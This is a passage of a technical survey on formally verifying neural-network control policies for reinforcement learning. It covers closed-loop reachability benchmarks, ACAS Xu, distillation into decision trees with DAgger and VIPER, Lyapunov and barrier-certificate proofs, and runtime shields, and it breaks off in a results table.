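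Verification tools can now check single decisions by networks with more than 300 to 400 neurons, a size they rarely exceeded according to *MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024). The 2026 problems include 400 on image classifiers with at least 2.5 million weights. α,β-CROWN left only 209 of all the 2026 problems undecided, so it must have settled at least 191 of the 400. But these 400 problems each cover only small changes to one image. A policy property may cover a large part of the state space, which can make it harder to verify even for a much smaller network.

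Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers for reinforcement learning policies on tasks including cart-pole and a lunar lander. Tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The survey also covers methods that map the whole region where a policy chooses an unsafe action, which is useful for retraining. For an aircraft-avoidance policy, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. About 0.06% of the sampled map was wrong, so it can guide repairs but does not prove safety.

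Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample (α,β-CROWN did so once). Many verifiers also model the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, although hardware rounds them. An important proof is worth confirming with a second, independent verifier. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

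### How errors grow in the closed loop

A closed-loop verifier carries a set of states through the network and the dynamics at every step. Each step adds some over-approximation, which later steps can magnify.

A simple example is a point at position x on a line, with a controller that moves it halfway to 0 at every step. The action is u = −x/2 and the next position is x + u. If the point starts in [−1, 1], it is within 0.001 of 0 after ten steps. With plain intervals, however, u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and x + u in [−1.5, 1.5], so the computed set grows by half at every step, reaching ±58 after ten steps and about ±640 million after 50. This happens because a controller works by choosing actions that oppose the current error, and plain intervals don't track which action goes with which error.

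The remedy is again to keep the link. If the verifier represents the action as −x/2 plus an error of at most ε, the next position is x/2 plus that error, and the accumulated error never exceeds

ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε

This works because the loop shrinks deviations. If it enlarged them by 10% per step, an error of 0.001 per step would add up to about 1.2 after 50 steps and 1.9 million after 200. Current tools refine the same idea. For example, CROWN-Reach describes the reachable states by polynomials with an error interval, and splits the start set when the result is too loose.

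Verification is also harder when the policy chooses between discrete actions. If a set of cart-pole states includes some where the policy pushes left and others where it pushes right, the verifier has to follow both actions, and the number of branches can double at each step.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four closed-loop verifiers on 12 benchmark problems. These are the results of three of the tools on some of the more informative problems:

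| System | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | proof, 3.2 s | proof, 2.9 s | proof, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | proof, 412 s | proof, 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | proof, 2.3 s | proof, 22 s | proof, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | proof, 33 s | proof, 3,466 s | no proof |
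| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | proof for a smaller start set, 227 s | no proof | no proof |

Cart-pole was harder to verify than the quadrotor, with a third as many state variables but ten times as many control steps. Unlike in the Gymnasium version, the controller's output varies continuously, and the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular speed must all stay within 0.001 of zero between seconds 8 and 10. CORA succeeded only after its team shrank the start set to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the over-approximation too large for most tools.

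The docking problem has gone unsolved for another year. Its controller was trained with reinforcement learning, and simulations suggest that it is safe, but the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. The JuliaReach team could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds.

All the controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can check for single decisions. The list of solved problems barely changed in 2025, so recent progress has mainly been in speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

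The verification result also depends on how the model represents the controller. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this model, a single pendulum violates its specification, while the other three tools prove that it meets the specification when the controller updates at fixed intervals.

### ACAS Xu: correct decisions and unsafe encounters

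The best-known case for comparing the two kinds of verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version used a large table of scores for the possible turn advisories in each situation. In 2016, Julian and colleagues proposed compressing this table into neural networks that need much less memory.

The standard benchmark has 45 such networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced the SMT solver Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of single decisions. Such a property can forbid the advisory "clear of conflict" throughout a region of dangerous encounters. They proved many of the properties, but some checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116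 seconds for each of the 186 pairs of network and property.

These proofs leave open whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that it does. They added a layer that rounds the state before it enters the network. This leaves finitely many inputs, so a program can treat the network as a large lookup table and work through them without analysing the weights, whatever the network's size. They then worked backwards from the collisions, computing which states could lead to one. If the search reaches a permitted start, there may be a path from that start to a collision. If it runs out of earlier states first, the rounded system is safe.

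The method was efficient enough to cover all valid starts and speeds, but it found many unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran confirmed that the original, unrounded networks also led to near mid-air collisions in these encounters, even with perfect sensors and perfectly executed turns. Some happened at more extreme speeds than those found by random simulation. Bak and Tran proved safety in more limited scenarios, but only for the rounded system. Unlike a proof, a counterexample from a simplified system is easy to test on the original by running it.

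Sasaki and colleagues' comparison includes VerticalCAS, a smaller relative of the system. It advises the pilot once a second to climb or descend, and the property to verify is that the aircraft stays out of the near-collision zone for ten steps. For the slowest of the four initial descent rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the property even if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration the advisory permits. For the next rate, the property holds if the pilot chooses the middle acceleration but fails with the worst one. For the two fastest rates, it fails with either choice. Each check takes less than half a second, so the hard part is deciding what to assume about the pilot.

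### Networks that are easier to verify

If verification fails because the bounds are too loose, a different network may help. The smallest change is to train the same architecture differently. In the navigation problem, the standard and robust controllers both have two hidden layers of 64 units, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one.

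A more thorough change is to redesign the network. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divided the state space into cells and trained a network to output the coefficients of a linear rule for each cell:

a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

All states in a cell share the same coefficients. After training, a program reads off one rule per cell, and the verifier uses these rules instead of the network, without approximating the policy. Cart-pole needed 16 cells, compared with 254 if each cell had a single fixed action. The rewards were similar to those of ordinary networks.

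The largest reported speed-up is 438 times, on a problem with three state variables. Verification took 3.29 seconds for the new design and 1,443 seconds for an ordinary network with four layers of 200 units. But the slower time came from running the older tool Verisig 2.0 on a single processor core. With 20 cores, the speed-up falls to 58 times. Against Polar, the faster of the two rival tools, the largest speed-up on any problem was 55 times. The policies also differ, because each came from its own training run, and some of the new ones are very simple. For example, the quadrotor's policy needed only one cell, so it uses a single set of linear formulas everywhere.

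The redesign also made some harder problems feasible. Tian and colleagues verified cart-pole in 151 seconds, whereas both rival tools stopped after 20 steps. They verified 15 steps of a quadrotor in 1,054 seconds, while the rivals completed two steps in two hours. CORA has since verified 50 steps of a quadrotor with an ordinary network in 33 seconds, although the controller and the task are different. It therefore makes sense to try a current verifier on the existing network before redesigning a policy because of the 2023 results.

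Another option is to distill the policy into several small networks. Dey and colleagues add a narrow layer just before the outputs of the original network and train one small network, with at most 16 neurons, to imitate each unit in that layer. The original's final linear layer then combines their outputs. For cart-pole, two networks with four neurons each kept the perfect score of 500 with about 3% of the original's parameters, while a single small network trained to imitate the whole policy scored only 97. The method did less well elsewhere. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, the average return fell from −61.6 to −76.8.

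To check the small networks, Dey and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and compute which actions are possible in each. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, with only position and speed as inputs, 252 boxes cover the whole state space, and the few with more than one possible action can be split again. But the study also includes a humanoid robot with 376 inputs. Splitting each input's range once would produce 2³⁷⁶ boxes, so a small network alone does not make such a policy verifiable over its whole state space.

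### Choosing a route

Whether to simplify the network depends first on the property to be verified. A property over time requires a model of the dynamics, unlike a property of a single decision. The size of the policy and the number of steps then determine whether verifying the original network is realistic.

| What is known of the dynamics | Property | Policy | Route to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
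| Not needed | One decision, for all states in a region | Small network, or a larger one with a small region | Search for counterexamples, then bound propagation with splitting |
| Not needed | Where the policy chooses unsafe actions | Small network | Exact mapping of the unsafe region, or sampling if that takes too long |
| Equations without randomness | Safety for up to about 50 steps | Up to about 1,000 neurons | Closed-loop verification of the original network |
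| Equations without randomness | Safety for hundreds of steps | Any network | A smaller start set, robust retraining, or a simpler policy such as a tree |
| Transition probabilities, exact or within bounds | Probability of failure | Small network or distilled policy | A finite MDP, or an interval MDP if only bounds are known |
| Only a simulator or recorded runs | Behaviour over time | Any | A finite model learned from data, or a statistical bound from test runs |

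The figures of 50 steps and 1,000 neurons come from the 2026 tools' results on benchmark problems and are not hard limits. A verifier can fail well below these figures if the dynamics are fast or the start set is wide.

The choice also depends on whether the policy may change. A team that can retrain can use a robust or redesigned network and verify the policy it will run. If the original network has to stay, for instance because it has already passed expensive field tests, it can be worth trying to verify it with days of computing time, or proving a narrower property, before turning to distillation.

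## Distilling a policy into a decision tree and proving things about it

A decision tree policy finds its action through a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one state variable with a fixed threshold, and each leaf holds an action. For cart-pole a very small tree can be enough. In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, distilled a network into a tree with five nodes, two for comparisons and three for actions:

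if θ ≤ −0.014, push left

otherwise, if ω ≤ −0.201, push left

otherwise, push right

Angles are in radians, so the first threshold, −0.014, is a lean of 0.8° to the left. To follow a box of states through this tree, a verifier compares the box's range of θ with that threshold and cuts the box in two there if the range contains it. It then does the same for ω. The pieces are also boxes, and each has a single action, so this step needs no over-approximation, whereas a neural network would require bounds on every unit.

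Comparing one variable at a time also limits what a small tree can represent. The rule "push right if θ + 0.2ω > 0" has a slanted boundary, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of comparisons. Precomputed features can help. When Farooq and Iqbal trained trees on their drones' raw observations, the trees matched the networks only 78.2% of the time. The 97.9% agreement came from trees that could also use features such as the distance to the nearest target.

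### Why copying recorded runs fails

The obvious way to obtain a tree is behavioural cloning, which means recording runs of the network (the teacher) and fitting a tree (the student) to the recorded state-action pairs. But a good cart-pole network keeps the pole close to upright, so the recordings contain almost no states where the pole leans by, say, 8°. If a small mistake by the tree lets the pole lean that far, the tree's next action is little better than a guess, and further mistakes become more likely.

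Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound for this method:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and ε is the student's error rate on the states the teacher visits. One factor of T comes from the T opportunities for a first mistake, and the other from the steps that can go wrong afterwards. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the student's expected total cost can exceed the teacher's by up to 40, even though the student matches the teacher on 99.9% of the states the teacher visits. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra cost does grow with T².

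Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data from the student's own runs. In the first round the teacher acts, and the student learns from the recording as before. In every later round the student acts, and the teacher only labels the visited states with the action it would have taken. These pairs join the data from all earlier rounds, and a new student learns from the whole collection. At the end, DAgger returns the student that does best in validation. The bound becomes

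J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + constant

where ε is now the error on states from the students' runs, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover at a cost of three steps, the middle term is 3 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.6 instead of 40.

A network is a convenient teacher because it can label millions of states. However, its labels may be poor in states that were rare in its training, and a student that imitates it imperfectly can easily reach such states.

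In cart-pole, u can also be very large. If the pole is about to fall, one wrong push loses all the remaining steps, and no teacher can recover them. Then u is close to T, and the bound is no better than T²ε. Bastani and colleagues call such states "critical states".

### How VIPER weights the states

Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, extends DAgger by making critical states count for more in training. It uses the network's action values as well as its actions. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and let V(s) be the return from following the network throughout. The weight of a state is the gap between the network's value and that of the worst action:

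w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

With γ = 0.99, the maximum return in cart-pole is 100. If the pole is nearly upright, the network can correct a wrong push, so both actions are worth about 100 and the weight is close to 0. If the pole is about to fall, the right push may still be worth 100 but the wrong one only 5, which gives a weight of 95.

VIPER then works as follows:

1. Run the current tree for a number of episodes. (In the first round, run the network.)
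2. Label every visited state with the network's action, and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, in which each state's probability is proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this sample with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly chooses the comparison that best separates the actions.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in validation.

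The weights follow from an exact identity. The return that a student loses relative to the network equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the student's run, where a is the student's action. A wrong action costs at most w(s), and exactly w(s) if there are only two actions. The resulting bound no longer contains u:

J(student) ≤ J(network) + Tε + lower-order terms

Because ε is a weighted error, a student that is accurate in critical states can have a small bound even if it often disagrees with the network elsewhere.

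Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a large prize just below its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The teacher walks left and then steps down. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at the left end, but wins nothing. A student that always goes right wins nearly as much as the teacher, despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere. Counting disagreements favours the first student, while the weighted error favours the second.

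The bound does not strictly apply to VIPER's trees, because its proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have. The bound also requires a number of rounds proportional to T² times the square of the largest weight. If T and the largest weight are both 200, that is 1.6 billion rounds before constants and logarithms, whereas Bastani and colleagues used 80 for their Atari Pong tree. The theory motivates the weights, but the evidence that they help comes from experiments.

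That evidence is strongest for the Atari game Pong, with a state consisting of numbers such as the ball's position and speed instead of the screen image. These are the smallest trees that reached a given score:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

When a network outputs action probabilities but no action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as the value. The weight then measures how much more probable the network makes one action than another, which may differ from how much the choice of action affects the return.

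### Toy Pong: a counterexample and two repairs

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they proved correctness for a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the policy moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The policy is correct if the paddle never misses the ball.

Proving that the paddle never misses the ball involves infinitely many steps, but the proof can be reduced to a check over 40 steps. The ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed of at least 1, so it has time to travel down and back up within 40 steps. If every start in the upper half leads back to the upper half in that time, the same argument applies again from there, so the paddle never misses.

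Both the tree and the ball's motion are linear within each of finitely many regions S₁, S₂, …, so linear constraints describe the game exactly:

for every t from 1 to 40 and every region Sᵢ: if sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ, then sₜ = Bᵢ sₜ₋₁

where Bᵢ is the matrix for region Sᵢ. The solver Z3 then looks for a run that satisfies these constraints, starts in the upper half and does not come back within 40 steps. If no such run exists, the policy never loses.

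A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues noticed that the published formula joins the regions with "or" instead of "and". With "or", a state outside even one region would satisfy the constraint, whatever state came next. Z3 could then use impossible runs as counterexamples, so it would always find one. Since Z3 did eventually return proofs, the code presumably used the correct formula.

Z3's counterexample was for the 31-node tree, which had lasted the full 250 steps in each of 50 test games. In the counterexample, the paddle moves back and forth until it misses. Bastani and colleagues examined this run by hand and found a region where the tree's action was clearly wrong. The original network did not fail on the same run, so the fault came from distillation.

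They repaired the game in two ways. One added a comparison at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the faulty region. The other left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units. Z3 proved in under five seconds per check that the policy never loses after either repair. A reviewer asked why lengthening the paddle was preferable to changing the policy. Lengthening the paddle is legitimate if engineers can alter the machine, but the proof then holds only for the altered machine. The first repair needs no new hardware and leaves the task unchanged.

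### Cart-pole for ten steps

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues trained a network to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. A tree with one comparison and two leaves matched the network's perfect reward of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that this tree keeps the pole above the required height, but only after two simplifications.

The first was to replace the physics with a linear formula, sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ. At a lean of 12°, replacing sin θ with θ changes the value by only 0.7%. But the formula doesn't account for this error, so the proof strictly applies only to the linear model. Adding a bounded error term at each step would fix that, and Bastani and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

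The ten-step limit matters much more, because it makes the property very weak. In the standard version of cart-pole, a policy that ignores the state and alternates between left and right also keeps the pole within 12° for ten steps from every permitted start. The pole leans about 6° in the worst case during those steps, but from the least favourable starts it falls at around step 20. A ten-step proof rules out policies that always push the same way, but it hardly shows that a policy can balance a pole.

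### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A policy can keep the pole up forever without bringing it to rest. Stability is the stronger requirement that every run starting near the goal state approaches it over time. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove stability for a cart-pole network and a tree distilled from it, both with a perfect reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward only requires that the pole doesn't fall too far, so training did not teach the policies to bring it to rest.

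The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V(s) that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every run. (This V is unrelated to the value function above.) A system with one variable shows how it works:

dx/dt = −x + x³, V(x) = x²

dV/dt = 2x (−x + x³) = −2x² (1 − x²)

V decreases whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and isn't 0. A run that starts in this range can't leave it, because V would have to increase, so x approaches 0. This makes the range a region of attraction. If x starts above 1, it grows without limit.

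For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used a weighted sum of squares and products of the four state variables, V(s) = sᵀPs. They chose the weights P so that V decreases under a linear approximation of the dynamics. They then looked for the largest ρ such that V also decreases under a more accurate approximation wherever V(s) ≤ ρ. This requires proving that certain polynomials are never negative, which a computer can do by rewriting them as sums of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y².

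Because the reinforcement learning policies were unstable, the researchers distilled a new tree from a conventional controller, an iterative linear quadratic regulator. The tree has three nodes, and its leaves contain linear formulas for the force instead of fixed pushes. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers all states within 0.03 of upright and at rest. After ten minutes, an exhaustive search had covered only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the region of attraction's volume.

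This result is useful, but it applies only to the tree, not to the network that reinforcement learning produced. The starting states it covers are closer to upright than the usual ones, which extend to 0.05. The proof uses a degree-5 Taylor approximation of the dynamics, which is very accurate near upright but again has no error bound. Bastani and colleagues analyse the formula in the leaf that contains the goal, and keep the part of its region of attraction that lies inside that leaf. But before settling, a run could cross into another leaf, where a different formula applies. Choosing ρ so that the whole region V(s) ≤ ρ fits inside the leaf would rule this out.

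### Robustness as a linear program

For robustness, the task is to find how far a given state s₀ can move before the tree's action changes. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the nearest state that reaches it:

minimise ε, subject to |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every variable i, and every comparison on the path to the leaf

The answer is the smallest result over all these leaves. For example, the five-node cart-pole tree pushes right in a state with θ = 0.02 and ω = 0.1. The first "left" leaf requires θ ≤ −0.014, which is 0.034 away, and the second requires ω ≤ −0.201, which is 0.301 away. Sensor errors below 0.034 in every variable therefore cannot change the action. Since the variables have different units, an engineer would normally rescale them before comparing these distances.

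For the 769-node Atari Pong tree, each query took just under 2.9 seconds, and the result ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 over five random states. Queries on the larger DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds each. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The comparison is somewhat indirect because Reluplex checked a separate network, not the tree's teacher. The teacher plays from screen images, while the separate network was trained on the same short list of numbers as the tree. Network verifiers have also become much faster since then. On the other hand, Reluplex found the distance to the nearest input that changes the action only to within 0.1, whereas the linear program was accurate to 0.00001.

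### Longer runs and the time between steps

Proofs over many steps are hard even for trees. König and colleagues used VIPER to distill 21 cart-pole trees, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. None passed the 200-step check, and a search of 100 million random starts found actual failures for 20 of them. Most of the trees were poor policies. Only three averaged at least 490 out of 500, and the search found failures for two of those.

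The verifier tracks boxes of states through the tree and the physics. Each step over-approximates the box by a median of at most 0.02% of its width. But when a slightly oversized box just crosses a threshold, the verifier has to cut off a thin piece and follow it with the opposite action, although perhaps no real run ever gets there. Because a tree can assign opposite actions to neighbouring states, these pieces quickly move away from the rest of the box and split again.

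The verifier can also use zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with slanted sides. They follow linear motion exactly, but cutting one at a threshold usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope and must be enlarged into one. König and colleagues chose boxes for cart-pole, where the action switches often, and zonotopes for a car climbing out of a valley, where position and speed are closely linked.

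Schilling and colleagues proved that verifying a decision tree over unlimited time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, even if each action only adds a fixed amount to each variable. This is because the variables can act as the memory of a simple computer and the tree as its program. Over a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and such problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. In practice, they found that the number of times the reachable set crosses a threshold matters more than the size of the tree.

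The proofs so far also check the system only once per control step. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a drone that is inside its safety corridor at every step but briefly leaves it in between. To catch this, their verifier uses the differential equations to compute one set that encloses all states during the control period and another that encloses the states at its end. It checks the first set for safety and passes the second through the tree to find the next actions. For a quadrotor controlled by a 177-node tree, the proof took less than seven minutes. An earlier proof for the network they distilled the tree from split the starting states into 16 parts and took 10 to 59 minutes for each.

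They also proved that the five-node cart-pole tree keeps the pole up forever. The start set contains the usual box and a second one with angular speeds of up to 0.2. The verifier showed that the pole stays within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of upright for the first half second. By then, every combination of angle and angular speed reachable at the start of a control period already lay inside the sets from earlier periods, so further steps can only repeat what the verifier has already covered.

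This proof does not cover the cart's position. The tree never uses x or v, so angles and angular speeds were enough for the proof, but nothing in the tree steers the cart back to the middle. The proof therefore does not rule out the cart running off the end of its track, which would violate the 200-step property that König and colleagues checked. Schilling and colleagues also tried a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down, and could not verify it.

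Some policies average or add up the outputs of many trees. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends verification to these ensembles by grouping states by which of a chosen list of conditions they satisfy. Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles, then helps determine which groups can follow which. The groups over-approximate the real behaviour, so a safety proof for them also holds for the policy.

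### How much performance a tree loses

Distilled trees usually perform almost as well as the original networks on simple tasks, but often fall short on harder ones. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, into a tree with 9,757 nodes. The tree scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network, but they did not try to verify the tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started from a much better half-cheetah network that scored 8,898, but their tree, limited to 1,024 leaves, scored only 5,023. On cart-pole, a simpler task, their tree scored 488 and the network 500.

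*DiPRL* (2026) reports similar results for VIPER itself. VIPER matched its teacher network on cart-pole but scored 164 on a lunar lander task, compared with the network's 283. On DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, VIPER scored 0.55 and the network 0.97. A tree can sometimes outperform its teacher. In another lunar lander test by Ringer and Tokic, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. They suspect the network had overfitted.

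Ringer and Tokic also shrink trees after distillation. Their best method counts how often each node is visited, removes the least visited ones and runs the tree again to check that its score hasn't dropped too far. This reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing reward. However, rarely visited nodes may be the most important for safety, because they can contain the response to a pole that is about to fall. A score averaged over a few test runs can easily miss the effect of removing them. It is therefore safer to verify the tree after pruning it.

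### Trees without the distillation gap

Small trees do not always need a teacher. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, in *In Search of Trees* (2025), search through all trees up to a given size, with thresholds from a fixed grid, and return the best one. The number of candidates is enormous. With ten thresholds for each of cart-pole's four variables, there are 40 possible comparisons, and a full tree of depth three has seven comparisons and eight leaves:

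40⁷ × 2⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹³ trees

The search uses past runs to skip most of the candidate trees. Suppose a tree compares a variable with 1, and the smallest value above 1 that occurs in its run is 2.3. Changing the threshold to 2 would not change any decision, so the search skips to 3. For cart-pole trees of depth two, this cut the number of trees to run from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 to 0.2 seconds.

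Searching for a depth-three tree took 24 minutes on average with ten thresholds per variable, but only 10 seconds with 15. The finer grid contained a tree that balanced the pole for the maximum 10,000 steps, and the search could stop as soon as it found one. The tree it finds is optimal only for the chosen grid and start states. A tree that balances the pole from 100 sampled starts can still fail from others, so it needs the same verification as a distilled tree.

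Another way to avoid the gap is to convert the network exactly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents an algorithm that turns a ReLU network with discrete actions into a tree that always chooses the same action. Any property proved for this tree also holds for the network. The tree's nodes must test weighted sums of variables instead of single variables, because ReLU units compute weighted sums. The algorithm removes redundant branches, but the tree can still grow very large if many units can be either on or off.

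A uniform grid is simpler than a tree but needs more boxes, because a tree can use large boxes where the action stays the same and small ones only near a boundary. *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) divides the state space into equal boxes, samples a few states in each, and assigns the box the action that the network chooses in most of them. It then checks temporal logic properties on the finite system of boxes. The time this takes depends on the number of boxes and hardly on the size of the network. For the car in the valley, the check covered 1.2 million boxes and took 45 minutes, although the start set was a single box only 0.0001 wide in each variable.

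König and colleagues keep the tree but automate the kind of repair Bastani and colleagues made by hand. They trace each failure back to earlier states, train further from those states and verify the tree again. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the same amount of training from ordinary starts. The average score fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the extra training used episodes of only 200 steps. For the car in the valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 for training from ordinary starts.

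## Distilling into short programs and finite-state controllers

Most of the trees so far choose from a short list of fixed actions. That suits cart-pole's two pushes, but many machines need a force or steering angle that varies continuously, and a short program can compute one with a formula. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a network that balances a pendulum into one line, where η is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular speed:

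a = −12.05 η − 5.87 ω

The program pushes back harder when the pendulum leans further to one side or swings faster that way. Longer programs combine several formulas with conditions for when to use each. Policies that have to remember earlier observations need a finite-state controller, which adds a small memory.

### A region the system cannot leave

Most of the proofs for trees follow the system one step at a time. With an inductive invariant, checking a single step is enough to prove safety for unlimited time. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. Since no single step leaves the set, no sequence of steps from a permitted start can reach an unsafe state.

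Take a system with one variable x that grows by 20% per step unless the action a counteracts it:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2 xₜ + aₜ

The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and is unsafe when |x| > 1. The program a = −0.1x is too weak. It gives xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ, so a run from 0.5 becomes unsafe after eight steps and no invariant exists. The program a = −0.7x gives xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ. Each step halves x, so the interval |x| ≤ c is an invariant for any c from 0.5 to 1.

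Zhu and colleagues describe the set with a function E, called a barrier certificate, which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. It has to meet three conditions:

E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s

E(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted start s

E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every step from s to s′

In the example, E(x) = x² − c² meets all three, because each step changes E by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x².

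An invariant can also allow for errors in the model. If an unknown disturbance of up to 0.25 is added at every step, the interval |x| ≤ 0.5 is still an invariant, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5. The interval |x| ≤ 1 remains an invariant for disturbances of up to 0.5.

### Guessing a program and adding cases

The method of Zhu and colleagues searches for the program and its invariant together:

1. Start with a linear formula whose coefficients are all zero. Run it in the environment and compare its actions with the network's in the states it visits. Adjust the coefficients by random search to reduce the difference, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
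2. Let E be a polynomial of degree 4 with unknown coefficients, and use a solver to look for values that meet the three conditions.
3. If the solver finds none, halve the range of start states and fit a new formula for the smaller range. Repeat until the solver succeeds.
4. If some permitted start lies outside every invariant found so far, fit another formula for the starts around it, and add it to the program as a new case.

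The start state in step 4 is the counterexample that drives the search, but it is weaker than one from a tree verifier. It shows only that the proof does not yet cover that state, where the existing formula may well be safe.

One example is a spring-like system with position x and speed y. The first formula, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that did not include the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The search then found a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered all permitted starting states. The finished program uses the first formula inside the first invariant and the second formula elsewhere.

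The search may never end, because the range of starting states can keep shrinking, but it did end on all 15 benchmarks. Cart-pole took 998 seconds and needed four cases. The proof shows that the pole stays within 30° of upright and the cart within 0.3 metres of the middle for unlimited time. However, it applies to a polynomial model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and doesn't cover what happens between steps. The proof by Schilling and colleagues for a five-node tree also has no time limit, but it leaves out the cart's position.

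The network is useful as a guide even though it isn't part of the final proof. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's action to between −1 and 1, their many attempts to train a safe linear program directly failed, but they quickly distilled one from a network.

### Running the program as a shield

The verified program can also make the original network safe to run. At each step, a shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would produce. If that state is inside the invariant, the machine carries out the network's action. Otherwise it carries out the program's action, which is proven to keep the state inside the invariant. The combined policy is therefore safe without any proof about the network, even where the network's actions differ from the program's, provided that the model is correct and the sensors report the true state.

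A shield with a larger invariant allows more of the network's actions. In the one-variable example, suppose x = 0.4 and the network outputs a = 0.2, which leads to x = 0.68. A shield with the invariant |x| ≤ 0.5 overrides this action, while one with |x| ≤ 1 allows it.

Zhu and colleagues tested each network in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps, or five million decisions. On seven of the 15 benchmarks the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The other eight networks all failed in some runs, and the shield prevented every failure. These are six of the eight:

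| System | State variables | Failures, network alone | Cases in program | Actions overruled | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
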